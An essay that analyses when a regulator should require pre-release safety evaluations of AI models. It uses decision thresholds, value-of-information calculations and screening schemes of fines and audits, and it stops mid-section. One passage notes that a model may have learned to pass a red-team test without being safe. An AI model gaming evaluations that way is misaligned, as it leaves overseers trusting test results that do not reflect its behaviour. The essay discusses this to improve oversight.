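# When Should a Regulator Require Safety Testing of an AI Model It Cannot Observe?

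## The regulator's decision and what it cannot observe

Pre-deployment evaluations test an AI model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its release. The large AI developers run them on their own models, and outside organisations and government institutes run them too, mostly with the developer's agreement. Governments are now debating when to make them compulsory. The decision is difficult because a regulator has to judge whether a test is worth requiring before it has the result, and it has never seen the model, which the developer has worked on for months.

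Suppose a developer announces that it will release a new model in two months. A regulator with the legal power to intervene can allow the release, refuse it, or require an evaluation first and decide after seeing the result. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the US Congress on November 10, 2026, would routinely require an evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer of a covered model would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would then generally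 have to act on the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

That last provision makes release the default. Approval regulation reverses this, so a firm cannot legally sell its product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. The United States already regulates new drugs and aircraft designs this way, and *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the same for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). For AI, the US federal government has so far relied on developers to consent to testing. By May 2026, five developers had agreed to pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

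### What an evaluation looks for and what it costs

How dangerous a release would be depends on the model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), and how well its safeguards hold. For example, a model might be capable of finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, as an example of a propensity. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and filters on its inputs and outputs.

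Evidence about one of these properties can be nearly useless for judging another. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might argue that its system is safe enough to deploy. If the model is weak, the developer can make an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. If the model has significantly more dangerous capabilities, the developer can no longer argue this and has to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to do harm. CAISI notes that developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing those versions is a sensible way to measure capability, but it does not show how well the released version's safeguards would withstand a determined user.

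Evaluations of the same risk can differ a great deal in difficulty and price. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model the segments of code in which the testers have planted a flaw. A model that fails with this much help probably could not manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that a model could. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities under highly realistic conditions and appears to be the most expensive. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheap test and moving to the more expensive ones only if the result is inconclusive or worrying.

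Automated tests can be cheap to run. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that running Cybench's hacking tasks on GPT-4.5, then an expensive model, cost about $197 at April 2025 prices. The hardest level of GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, cost about $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and about $9 on DeepSeek-R1. These estimates cover only the text going into and out of the model, and exclude the cost of the people who design the test, run it and interpret the result.

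The larger burdens are delay, staff time and the exposure of secrets. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is often only enough time to find the obvious problems. Longer access takes up the time of the developer's employees, who have to supervise it, and may delay the release. It also carries some risk of leaks. Evaluators who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can sometimes work out details of its architecture, and those who examine its filters learn how to get around them.

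Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements, controlled access and other precautions used in older industries can probably contain these risks. They point out that companies often submit to outside testing when no law requires it, which suggests that the benefits are worth the trouble. This is decent evidence about the limited access that companies now choose to give, but weaker evidence about the deeper access that a regulator might demand.

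The loss from a month's delay depends on how close the competition is. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company loses the most from careful development when being first to market is valuable, though they concede that AI may offer no such advantage, since late entrants often do better. A regulator should also count this loss differently than the company does. If a delayed release sends customers to a rival's equally good model, the developer loses revenue but society loses very little. The loss to society is whatever users could have done in the meantime with a model better than those already available.

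### Four situations under one name

Discussions of AI regulation tend to use "information asymmetry" for anything the regulator does not know. The term therefore covers at least four different situations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

Hidden information means that the developer knows its model's risk and the regulator does not. For example, a developer's tests may show that its model can write working attacks on unpatched software, and the developer may tell nobody outside the company. The regulator's problem is then to obtain information the developer already has.

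In shared ignorance, neither the developer nor the regulator knows the risk before testing. For example, a developer may have just finished training its largest model yet, and nobody has tried it on questions about making pathogens. *Certified Safe* gives an example from another industry. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. No one tested it for toxicity until doctors began to report deaths. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people. Ordering the company to disclose its safety results would not have revealed the danger, because it had no toxicity results to disclose.

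A developer always knows something about its model that the regulator does not, but neither may know what the model can do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) lists the usual private information: the choice of datasets, the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) and the training procedure. A developer can know all of this and still have a poor idea of the finished model's capabilities, particularly if capabilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. *Certified Safe* treats such jumps as a serious practical problem, while acknowledging that researchers dispute whether they are real or a product of how people measure performance. Knowing how a model was built does help a regulator guess at the risk and design better tests, but a developer that has this information is not necessarily hiding knowledge of what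 the model can do.

The developer and the regulator can also disagree about evidence they both have. Suppose a model finds most of the planted flaws in HonestCyberEval, and both sides have the full results. The developer says the test gave the model strong hints about where the flaws were, while the regulator thinks the model is good at exploiting them. A disclosure rule won't help, because neither side is hiding anything. A more realistic test might reduce the disagreement, but some of it may reflect how much risk each side is willing to accept.

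With hidden action, the regulator cannot see how much effort the developer puts into safety. A developer might cut its internal testing from six weeks to one to meet a launch date, and the release would look like any other from outside. *Certified Safe* cites a Washington Post report from July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to hurry through testing to meet a launch date. Askell and colleagues explain that a company gains little by making a product safer if customers cannot tell how safe it is. Effort also responds to the rules, unlike a fact about a finished model. A developer that expects an inspection may work harder beforehand, or it may work only on what the inspectors will look at.

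Hidden action can also produce shared ignorance, since a company that skimped on testing will not know what it has built.

### Thresholds and probabilities

These debates involve two thresholds. The trigger threshold is the level of some observable feature above which the regulator requires a model to be tested. The release threshold is the test result beyond which the regulator refuses or restricts release. A low trigger threshold combined with a lenient release threshold would mean many tests and very few refusals.

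The best-known trigger for required testing is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and so needs evaluation, if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a part of the code of practice, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may exceed the threshold within a few years. Computation is a useful trigger because it can be measured before anyone tests the model, but it is only a rough proxy for danger.

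Even a rough proxy is of no use to a regulator that cannot observe it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that arises when a company uses a model only in-house. The regulator needs to know the model's training computation, capabilities or use to establish that it has authority over the model, but it cannot compel the company to disclose this information until it has established that authority.

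Buhl and colleagues give an example of a release threshold in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No current test could directly measure a probability that small, so a developer would have to argue from evidence about capabilities and safeguards that the risk is below the threshold. The code of practice contains no such figure. Companies that sign it commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to put a model on the market (European Commission, Commitment 4).

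To get from a test result to a decision, a regulator needs three probabilities. The prior is the probability that the model is dangerous, as the regulator judges it before any test. The detection rate is the probability that the test flags a model that is dangerous, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it flags one that is safe. (Danger really comes in degrees. Treating it as yes or no keeps the arithmetic simple.)

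In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 models that look alike to the regulator are dangerous, so each has a 2% prior probability of being dangerous. A test with an 80% detection rate flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and misses 4. If its false alarm rate is 10%, it also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Of the 114 flagged models, 16 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 14%. Of the 886 unflagged models, 4 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the probability from 2% to just under 0.5%. Most of the flagged models are safe, even though the test is fairly good, because most of the models were safe to begin with.

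None of these numbers is fixed. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and more time can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, so a regulator can get a more accurate test by imposing a heavier burden. For the prior, Mougan and colleagues suggest starting from early indicators such as the training data, the development techniques and the planned scale of deployment, though developers keep several of these private.

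### When the developer's knowledge matters

A regulator should often find out what the developer knows before deciding whether to require a test. But that knowledge matters to the decision only if something the developer might know would change the regulator's best choice, and if the regulator can get it in a form it can believe without the effort outweighing the benefit of the better choice.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose a developer is about to release its most powerful model, and the developer's unpublished results would move the regulator's prior from 2% to either 1% or 10%. If requiring the evaluation is the best choice at all three values, the regulator can decide without seeing those results, though they may still help in designing or interpreting the test. Whether it is the best choice at all three depends on the costs and the two error rates.

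A minor update to an already evaluated model is more likely to meet the condition. For example, the developer may know that it has changed only the tone of the model's answers. If the regulator would skip the new evaluation if it knew this too, the knowledge could save everyone a month.

The regulator must also decide whether to believe a developer that calls its update minor, since any developer in a hurry would like to say so. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This form of disclosure takes little effort and exposes no secrets, but it is only as reliable as the company giving it. Checking the claim properly may require access to records, staff and perhaps the model itself. In the extreme case, only the evaluation itself would convincingly show that a model is safe,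 so the regulator may as well require it.

Whether to inspect the developer's records first also depends on what the inspection costs. Suppose an evaluation would cost society $20 million, mostly through delay, and the regulator sees a 30% chance that the records would justify skipping it (these numbers are also invented). Inspecting the records is then worth at most 30% of $20 million, or $6 million, and somewhat less if the records could mislead. An $8 million inspection would not be worth the money, even though it has a real chance of changing the decision.

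Mougan and colleagues address a closely related question in EU law. Under the principle of proportionality, a regulator may not impose a measure if a less restrictive one would be equally effective, and they report that no clear scientific method yet exists for deciding when an evaluation meets that requirement. They compare evaluations only with other evaluations, but by the same reasoning, asking the developer what it already knows could be the less restrictive measure, provided the answer is as informative as a test would be.

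Under shared ignorance, the developer doesn't know whether its model is dangerous either, so effort spent trying to get the answer from it is wasted. But a regulator often can't tell whether the developer knows. A developer that says it has not tested its model for some danger may be telling the truth, or it may be withholding results.

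## When a test is worth its cost

Suppose a regulator knows only that some fraction of the models it reviews are dangerous, and cannot tell which. It must then apply the same policy to every model: release it untested, refuse it, or require a test and follow the result. The best policy depends on three probabilities and three amounts. The probabilities are the prior p that a model is dangerous, the test's detection rate d and its false alarm rate f. The amounts are the benefit B to society of releasing a safe model, the loss L from releasing a dangerous one, and the cost c of the test.

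B includes only the benefit to society beyond what existing models provide. L likewise includes only the added danger, so it is small if attackers can already get an equally dangerous model.

### The decision rule

Averaged over many models, releasing them all untested is worth (1 − p)B − pL. Refusing them all is worth 0.

If the regulator requires a test, it releases the models that pass and refuses the rest. A fraction (1 − p)(1 − f) of the models are safe and pass, and each of these brings the benefit B. A fraction p(1 − d) are dangerous but pass, and each of these causes a loss L. Every model costs c to test. Testing is therefore worth (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c per model.

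Compared with releasing everything, testing prevents the loss L whenever it catches a dangerous model, but gives up the benefit B whenever it flags a safe one. Setting the two values equal and solving for p shows that testing beats release when

p > (c + fB) / (dL + fB).

Testing beats refusal when enough of the models that pass are safe, which works out to

p < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − d)L).

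The testing range consists of the priors between these two limits. The regulator should release a model without testing it if the prior is below this range, and refuse it without testing if the prior is above.

Doctors have used the same rule for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. In this comparison, a dangerous model corresponds to a sick patient, and refusing release corresponds to treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that the two thresholds replace the single one a doctor would use if no test existed. For a regulator without a test, that single threshold is B / (B + L), the prior at which release and refusal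 are equally good.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Let B be 100, L be 900 and c be 5, and let the test catch 80% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones. Release is then worth 100 − 1,000p and testing is worth 85 − 270p.

| Prior | Release untested | Test | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 82.3 | 0 | Release |
| 3% | 70 | 76.9 | 0 | Test |
| 13% | −30 | 49.9 | 0 | Test |
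| 23% | −130 | 22.9 | 0 | Test |
| 25% | −150 | 17.5 | 0 | Test |
| 40% | −300 | −23 | 0 | Refuse |

The test is worth its cost when the regulator's prior probability that the model is dangerous is between about 2.1% and 31.5%. If the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, that range would shrink to between about 4.1% and 13.5%. If this weaker test also cost 40 instead of 5, it would not be worth running at any prior.

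A test is most valuable when the regulator is indifferent between release and refusal, which here happens at a prior of 10%. At that point it is worth (d − f) × BL / (B + L) before subtracting its cost, so a test that costs more than this is never worth running. The maximum is 63 for the test that catches 80% of dangerous models and 27 for the one that catches 40%. A cost of 40 is therefore too high for the weaker test at any prior.

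A test can be informative and still not be worth its cost. At a prior of 2%, the regulator would refuse the models that the better test flags, since their 14% probability of danger is above the 10% threshold for refusal. But releasing every model untested is worth 80 per model, while testing is worth 79.6. The test catches slightly too few dangerous models to make up for its cost and its false alarms.

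Real tests can also cost more than they are worth. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) describes an early analysis of lifetime rodent bioassays, which expose rodents to a chemical over their whole lives to see whether it causes cancer. The analysis used the same two kinds of error as the rule above and found that the tests were not cost-effective for most chemicals.

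The most a test can cost and still be worthwhile also varies a great deal between fields. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) examines a procedure that uses existing predictions when they settle a decision and gathers more evidence when they do not. In a materials dataset, gathering evidence about one electronic property was worthwhile as long as each piece cost less than about 21% of the cost of a wrong decision. The limit was about 1.2% in a chemical toxicity dataset. Neither dataset is about the safety of AI models, but the gap suggests a regulator should be wary of borrowing a figure from another field.

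The formulas treat the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f as fixed, but many tests produce a score, and both rates then depend on the chosen pass mark. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little, because the best pass mark depends on how likely the disease was before the test. The same applies to AI evaluations. Suppose a lenient pass mark gives a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 3%, while a strict one gives 90% and 25%. The lenient mark makes testing worthwhile at priors as low as 1.5%, and the strict one makes it worthwhile at priors as high as 42%. Testing is therefore worthwhile over a wider range of priors when the regulator can choose the pass mark.

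The pass mark should also depend on the stakes, which conventional thresholds for statistical significance don't take into account. *Credible Social Planning Under Uncertainty* (Manski 2023) discusses an early trial of a pair of drugs for severe COVID-19. Of the 99 patients who received the drugs, 19 died within 28 days, compared with 25 of the 100 who received standard care alone. The researchers reported no benefit because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski thinks a doctor could reasonably have treated the result as suggestive evidence in favour of the drugs. Similarly, a regulator that refuses a model only when the evidence of danger is statistically significant may release models that it should refuse. In the example above, it should refuse any model whose probability of danger after testing exceeds 10%.

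### What the developer's knowledge is worth

Now suppose that half the models carry a 3% risk and half carry a 23% risk. Developers know which kind they have, but the regulator knows only that the average is 13%. Both risks lie inside the testing range, so the regulator would test every model even if it knew each one's risk. That information would therefore be worth nothing to the regulator, even though one group is almost eight times as likely to be dangerous as the other.

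If the risks are 1% and 25% instead, the average is still 13%, but the knowledge has some value. The regulator should still test the 25% models but release the 1% models untested, which raises the value of each 1% model from 82.3 to 90. This gain of 7.7 applies to half the models, so it averages 3.85 per model overall.

Analysts call this gain the value of information, meaning how much better decisions turn out, on average, when the decision maker has the information. Hagiwara and colleagues point out that no real information can be worth more than perfect information. Suppose 13% of models were dangerous and developers knew for certain which ones. A regulator with this knowledge could release every safe model and refuse every dangerous one without testing any, which would be worth 87 per model, compared with 49.9 for testing every model. At this average risk, the developers' knowledge could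 therefore be worth anything from 0 to 37.1 per model, depending on how much they know.

The value of telling the two groups apart also depends on the quality of the test. With the weaker test, which catches only 40% of dangerous models, the testing range no longer includes 3% or 23%. A regulator that could tell the groups apart would release the 3% models and refuse the 23% ones, which is worth 35 per model on average. If it couldn't, it would test every model and get 3.1. Knowing which group a model belongs to is therefore worth 31.9 per model with the weaker test, compared with nothing with the good one.

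I think this is the most useful result because it shows when a regulator should put effort into learning what developers know. If tests are accurate and cheap, the regulator can usually just test. If they are poor or expensive, the developer's knowledge may be worth more than the test, provided the developer has any and the regulator can get the developer to reveal it.

### A regulator without a single prior

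All of this assumes the regulator can name a prior probability of danger. Often it can't, or at least can't defend the number it names. Its experts might agree only that the probability is between 0 and 20%.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes several ways to decide in such a case. One is to pick a probability for each possibility and maximise the average result, as in the calculations above. Another, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Manski mostly uses a third, minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the choice the regulator would have made if it had known the truth. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

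In the example, testing has the smallest maximum regret. Releasing everything has its largest regret if the true prior is 20%. Release is then worth −100 and testing is worth 31, so the regret is 131. Refusing everything has its largest regret if all the models are safe, because the regulator then gives up a benefit of 100 per model. Testing also has its largest regret if all the models are safe, but that regret is only 15, with 10 from false alarms and 5 from the cost of the test.

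The answer does not depend much on the 20% figure. If the lowest credible prior is 0, testing has the smallest maximum regret whenever the highest credible prior is between about 4.1% and 68.5%. Experts who disagree strongly about how common dangerous models are may therefore still agree to require the test, but only if they agree on B, L, d, f and c.

Maximin can be much more restrictive. If the prior could be as high as 40%, testing might be worth as little as −23 while refusal is always worth 0, so maximin recommends refusal. Minimax regret still recommends testing, because the maximum regret is 23 for testing and 100 for refusal. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives a similar reason for the popularity of minimax regret in infrastructure planning, which is that it seems unwise to give up large gains in most scenarios for a tiny improvement in one.

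Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change how someone chooses between the others. Suppose, for example, that the prior lies between 0 and 19%. Release has a smaller maximum regret than refusal (90 against 100) if no test exists, but a larger one (about 124 against 100) once a test is available, even though nothing about release or refusal has changed. Manski replies that this kind of consistency matters only if violating it makes people worse off. He notes that when minimax regret recommends a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. The objection hardly matters for this regulator, because it would choose the test whenever one was available.

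More strangely, minimax regret implies that the regulator should not test every model. Manski shows that when a planner can treat identical cases differently and it is unclear which of two options is better, the planner always minimizes maximum regret by mixing them. The two options here are testing and release without testing, because testing is better than refusal at every prior from 0 to 20%. By his formula, the regulator should release about 10% of models untested, chosen at random, and test the rest, which would reduce the maximum regret from 15 to about 13.5.

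I doubt that a regulator should do this. The gain is small, and the developers it exempted would get a head start over competitors with identical models. The argument also relies on errors being spread over many separate cases, whereas a single very dangerous release could outweigh all the others. But Manski's other reason for mixing treatments is that it produces evidence for later decisions. A regulator that normally releases low-risk models untested could test a few at random to check whether they really are low-risk. This seems a more sensible use of randomness than exempting models it would otherwise test.

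If a regulator dislikes unknown probabilities, its decision to test may also depend on what it would do without a test. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* finds that when the probability of disease is uncertain, this dislike makes a doctor more inclined to test if they would otherwise leave the patient untreated, and less inclined if they would otherwise treat. Likewise, uncertainty about the prior should push such a regulator towards testing if it releases models by default, and away from testing if it refuses them by default.

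### Catastrophes, delays and tests that change nothing

The worse a dangerous release would be, the stronger the case for testing, but only when the prior is low. If L is 9,000 instead of 900, the testing range moves down to between about 0.2% and 4.5%. The regulator should now refuse a model with a 13% prior, which it should have tested when L was 900. The test misses one dangerous model in five, so with the higher L, a pass does not lower the risk enough. To justify testing at a 13% prior, the test would have to catch about 94% of dangerous models.

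The relevant detection rate is the one for the model as people will actually use it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. A pass is evidence of safety only if the sample is large enough to distinguish a real effect from chance and the test inputs resemble those in deployment. The result must also hold beyond the prompts used, since a model may simply have learned to pass the test. A regulator that assumes a detection rate of 80% when one of these conditions fails could approve models it should have refused.

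The detection rate may be close to zero for some dangers because nobody has thought to look for them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases of the kind Buhl and colleagues describe cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Minimax regret does not solve this problem either because, as Manski acknowledges, decision theory assumes the decision maker can list all the possibilities.

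The size of L is disputed. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, getting developers to apply criteria for acceptable risk more consistently is an unsolved problem. Medicine has had much longer to work on the equivalent question, but *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the probability at which a doctor should treat. A regulator should therefore publish the values of B and L it has assumed, so that others can see how much the decision depends on them.

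A regulator that refuses a model this month can often approve it next month, but no one can recall a model once its weights are on thousands of computers. Valuing refusal at 0 also ignores the chance of approving the model later. If a refused model instead keeps a value of 10, because the developer may fix it and try again, the testing range moves down slightly, to between about 1.9% and 28.9%. The regulator should then be somewhat quicker both to test and to refuse.

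But waiting does not teach people everything they need to know. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a technology both by using more of it, which is risky because it can't be undone, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The paper argues for a limit on the speed of development that adapts as people learn. For a regulator deciding on a single AI model, the closest equivalent might be a release to a small group first. The rule above omits this option, which could be better than the other three if early users revealed the danger before it became widespread.

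Tests can also cause harm. Pauker and Kassirer included the risks of the diagnostic test in their thresholds, since some medical tests injure patients. The equivalent risk in AI evaluations is leaks. If the harm is the same for every model, the regulator can add it to c. If it comes mainly from testing dangerous models, it narrows the range mostly by lowering its upper limit. For example, if testing a dangerous model causes an extra expected loss of 90, the upper limit falls from 31.5% to about 23.6%, while the lower limit rises only to about 2.3%.

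A more ordinary harm of testing is delay. Hagiwara and colleagues compare two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are already exposed. The quick test takes a year and costs $5,000. The thorough test takes five years and costs $5 million, but leaves much less uncertainty. In one scenario, the quick test reduced the expected cost to society by about $7 billion, but the thorough test increased it by about $2.3 billion because people remained exposed while the regulator waited. Both tests were worthwhile when the regulator knew more at the start and had less reason to act immediately.

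For an unreleased AI model, waiting has the opposite effect, because it holds back the benefits and prevents the harm. A model already in use is more like the chemical, so a regulator that waits for a thorough test before restricting the model may be making the same mistake.

Delay matters most when a product has a short useful life. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* finds that over short time horizons, making toxicity tests five times faster is worth many times more than making them five times cheaper. If an AI model will be out of date in a year, a one-month test uses up about a twelfth of the model's benefit. In the worked example, this delay narrows the testing range to between about 3.1% and 29.5%.

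Finally, even a free, instant test can't improve the regulator's decision if the regulator would make the same decision whatever the result. In the original example, if the prior probability that a model is dangerous is below about 1.4%, a flag would still leave the probability below 10%, so the regulator would release the model anyway. If the prior is above about 33%, the regulator would refuse the model even if it passed. A regulator can check for this before requiring a test by asking what it would do after a flag and after a pass. A test that wouldn't change the decision might still help the developer fix the model or help the regulator judge later models.

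A legal deadline can make a test useless in the same way. Under the American AI Security Act, a 90-day evaluation would finish too late to affect the release, however accurate it was.

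## Screening developers who know their model's risk

If a regulator exempts every developer that calls its model "low risk" from testing, it should expect every developer to make that claim. Suppose again that half the models carry a 1% risk and half a 25% risk, and that developers know which kind they have. The regulator would like to test only the 25% models. But the developers of those models lose nothing by claiming a 1% risk, and they avoid a test they might fail, so they will claim it too.

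In screening, the regulator offers two or more options, designed so that developers with different private knowledge of their models' risk prefer different ones. It then infers the risk from each developer's choice instead of asking about it directly.

### Monopolies with unknown costs

Economists have solved this problem for monopolies. A government that regulates a water or railway company wants prices close to the company's costs, but only the company knows those costs, and it has an incentive to exaggerate them. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives the best policy for this case. The regulator bases both the price and the subsidy on the cost the company reports, so that the company never loses money and never gains from misreporting. For example, a company that reports high costs might get a higher price but a smaller subsidy.

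Baron and Myerson took the company's costs as fixed. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986) assumed the company could reduce them through effort, which the regulator can't see either. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), their regulator sees only the final cost, so it can't tell an efficient company from a hard-working one. Their solution is to offer a menu of contracts. A company with low costs prefers a contract that pays a fixed amount and lets it keep what it saves, while a company with high costs prefers one that reimburses more of its spending. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, each type of producer then chooses the right contract purely out of self-interest.

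To learn which companies are efficient, the regulator has to let the efficient ones keep some extra profit, because otherwise they would pose as inefficient.

### A menu for two kinds of developer

The same idea works for safety tests, at least in theory. As before, the test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose each developer earns 40 from releasing its model and pays the test's cost of 5, and a dangerous model always causes harm once released. The regulator offers two options. A developer can take the test and release the model if it passes, with no further liability, or it can skip the test and pay a fine F if the model causes harm.

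A 1% model passes the test 89.3% of the time, so taking the test is worth 0.893 × 40 − 5 = 30.72 to its developer. A 25% model passes 72.5% of the time, which makes the test worth 24. Skipping the test is worth 40 − 0.01F to the first developer and 40 − 0.25F to the second.

| Fine F | 1% developer: skip (test is worth 30.72) | 25% developer: skip (test is worth 24) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | Both skip |
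| 50 | 39.5 | 27.5 | Both skip |
| 100 | 39 | 15 | Only the 25% developer takes the test |
| 900 | 31 | −185 | Only the 25% developer takes the test |
| 1,000 | 30 | −210 | Both take the test |

Any fine between 64 and 928 separates the two groups. The developer of the riskier model gains more by avoiding the test (16, compared with 9.28), but its expected fine is 25 times as large.

The range is wide enough that the regulator doesn't need precise knowledge of the developer's finances. If the release were worth 80 instead of 40, any fine between 108 and 1,356 would separate the groups, so a fine of 500 works in both cases. The fine also doesn't have to match the harm. In this example, a dangerous release causes 900 in harm to society, but a fine of 64 is enough to make the riskier developers take the test.

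Developers have little reason to object to such a menu. With a fine of 100, those with 1% models expect to earn 39, compared with 30.72 under compulsory testing, and the others get 24 either way. But a developer whose model has passed has no financial reason to fix dangers that the test missed. The regulator could make tested developers liable too, but the fine would then have to be between 80 and 1,160.

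### Developers that cannot pay

The fine works only if the regulator can trace the harm to the model and the developer can pay. Suppose the developer's assets are 1,000 and investigators can trace harm to the responsible model only 5% of the time, perhaps because attackers rarely reveal which model helped them. The highest fine a developer with a 25% model can expect is then 0.25 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 12.5. This is less than the 16 it gains by avoiding the test, so both developers skip it. Economists call this pooling, because the regulator can no longer tell the developers apart by their choices.

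A fine of 1,280 would restore the separation, but limited liability means the developer can't be made to pay more than it has. Better tracing could also restore it. If the developer has assets of 1,000, investigators would need to trace at least 6.4% of harms.

If the menu separates the two groups, it is worth an average of 53.75 per model to society, 3.85 more than testing everyone. If the groups pool and both skip the test, every model is released untested and the average falls to −30, 79.9 less than testing everyone. The regulator should therefore offer the menu only if it is more than about 95% sure that developers will separate.

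The required confidence is much lower when the test is poor. Suppose the regulator has the weaker test, which catches only 40% of dangerous models, and the risks are 3% and 23%. It could drop the test and let any developer that accepts a fine for harm release its model. A fine between about 174 and 1,333 would make the developers of the 23% models withdraw. If this works, it is worth 31.9 more per model than testing everyone. If every developer releases anyway, it is worth 33.1 less, so the regulator needs to be only about 51% sure that the fine will work.

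A regulator could require developers that skip the test to deposit the money in advance or to buy insurance. A deposit of 1,280 would separate the groups in the example, but it would also exclude any small company that couldn't raise it, however safe its model. Insurance moves the problem to the insurer, which has to find out how risky the model is before setting the premium.

A regulator that can neither tax nor subsidise companies may have to give up on separation. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reexamine Baron and Myerson's monopoly under this restriction. They find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap that is the same whatever the company's costs. The closest equivalent in AI would be one testing rule for all developers.

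### Auditing the developer's records

The regulator can punish developers for lying instead of making them pay for harm. Suppose developers have no liability, and any developer that claims a 1% risk can release its model untested. The regulator picks some of these developers at random and inspects their internal test results. If the results show that a developer knew its risk was 25%, it pays a penalty of 200 and must have the model tested.

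A developer with a 25% model gets 24 by reporting honestly, 40 by lying if nobody checks the claim, and 24 − 200 = −176 by lying if the regulator audits it. The developer therefore gains nothing by lying once the regulator audits about 7.4% of the claims (16 out of 216). Robert Townsend introduced this kind of model in 1979 and called it costly state verification. One side knows something that the other can learn only by paying for an inspection, and the two agree in advance which reports will lead to one.

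Audits can be worthwhile even if they are expensive, because the regulator needs so few of them. Each 1% model that skips the test saves society 7.7. If the regulator audits 7.4% of these models, each audit could cost up to about 104, more than 20 times as much as the test, before the audits used up the savings.

The necessary audit rate depends on the penalty and how good the auditors are. With a penalty of 50, the regulator would have to audit about 24% of claims. If auditors recognised only half of the false claims, it would have to audit about 15% even with a penalty of 200. Even if auditors wrongly condemned one honest developer in 20, a developer with a 1% model would lose only about 0.8 on average and would still much prefer to skip the test.

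A regulator can also save money by waiting for something to go wrong before it looks at the records. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, point out that a regulator can wait until after deployment to check whether a company followed the rules for its behavior before deployment. Their main example is a bank that uses an algorithm to approve loans. A regulator that judges the bank only by how many borrowers default may punish it for a recession, but a regulator that examines the algorithm can assess whether the bank's decisions were reasonable given what it knew.

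For AI models, this would remove the upper limit on the fine. In the menu above, a fine over 928 makes even the 1% developers take the test, because they pay it whenever their model causes harm. If the regulator checks the records after harm and fines only developers that lied, honest ones never pay, so the fine can be as large as the developer's assets. But the regulator still has to trace the harm to the model, and by then the harm has happened. Random audits before release avoid both problems, though they can only uncover risks that the developer has recorded.

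### Making bad products unprofitable

A regulator can screen developers using their expectations about the test. A developer that knows its model is dangerous also knows that the model will probably fail, so the regulator can set the price of taking part high enough that only developers with good models expect to profit. This approach doesn't need something to go wrong first, as a fine does, or records to inspect, as an audit does.

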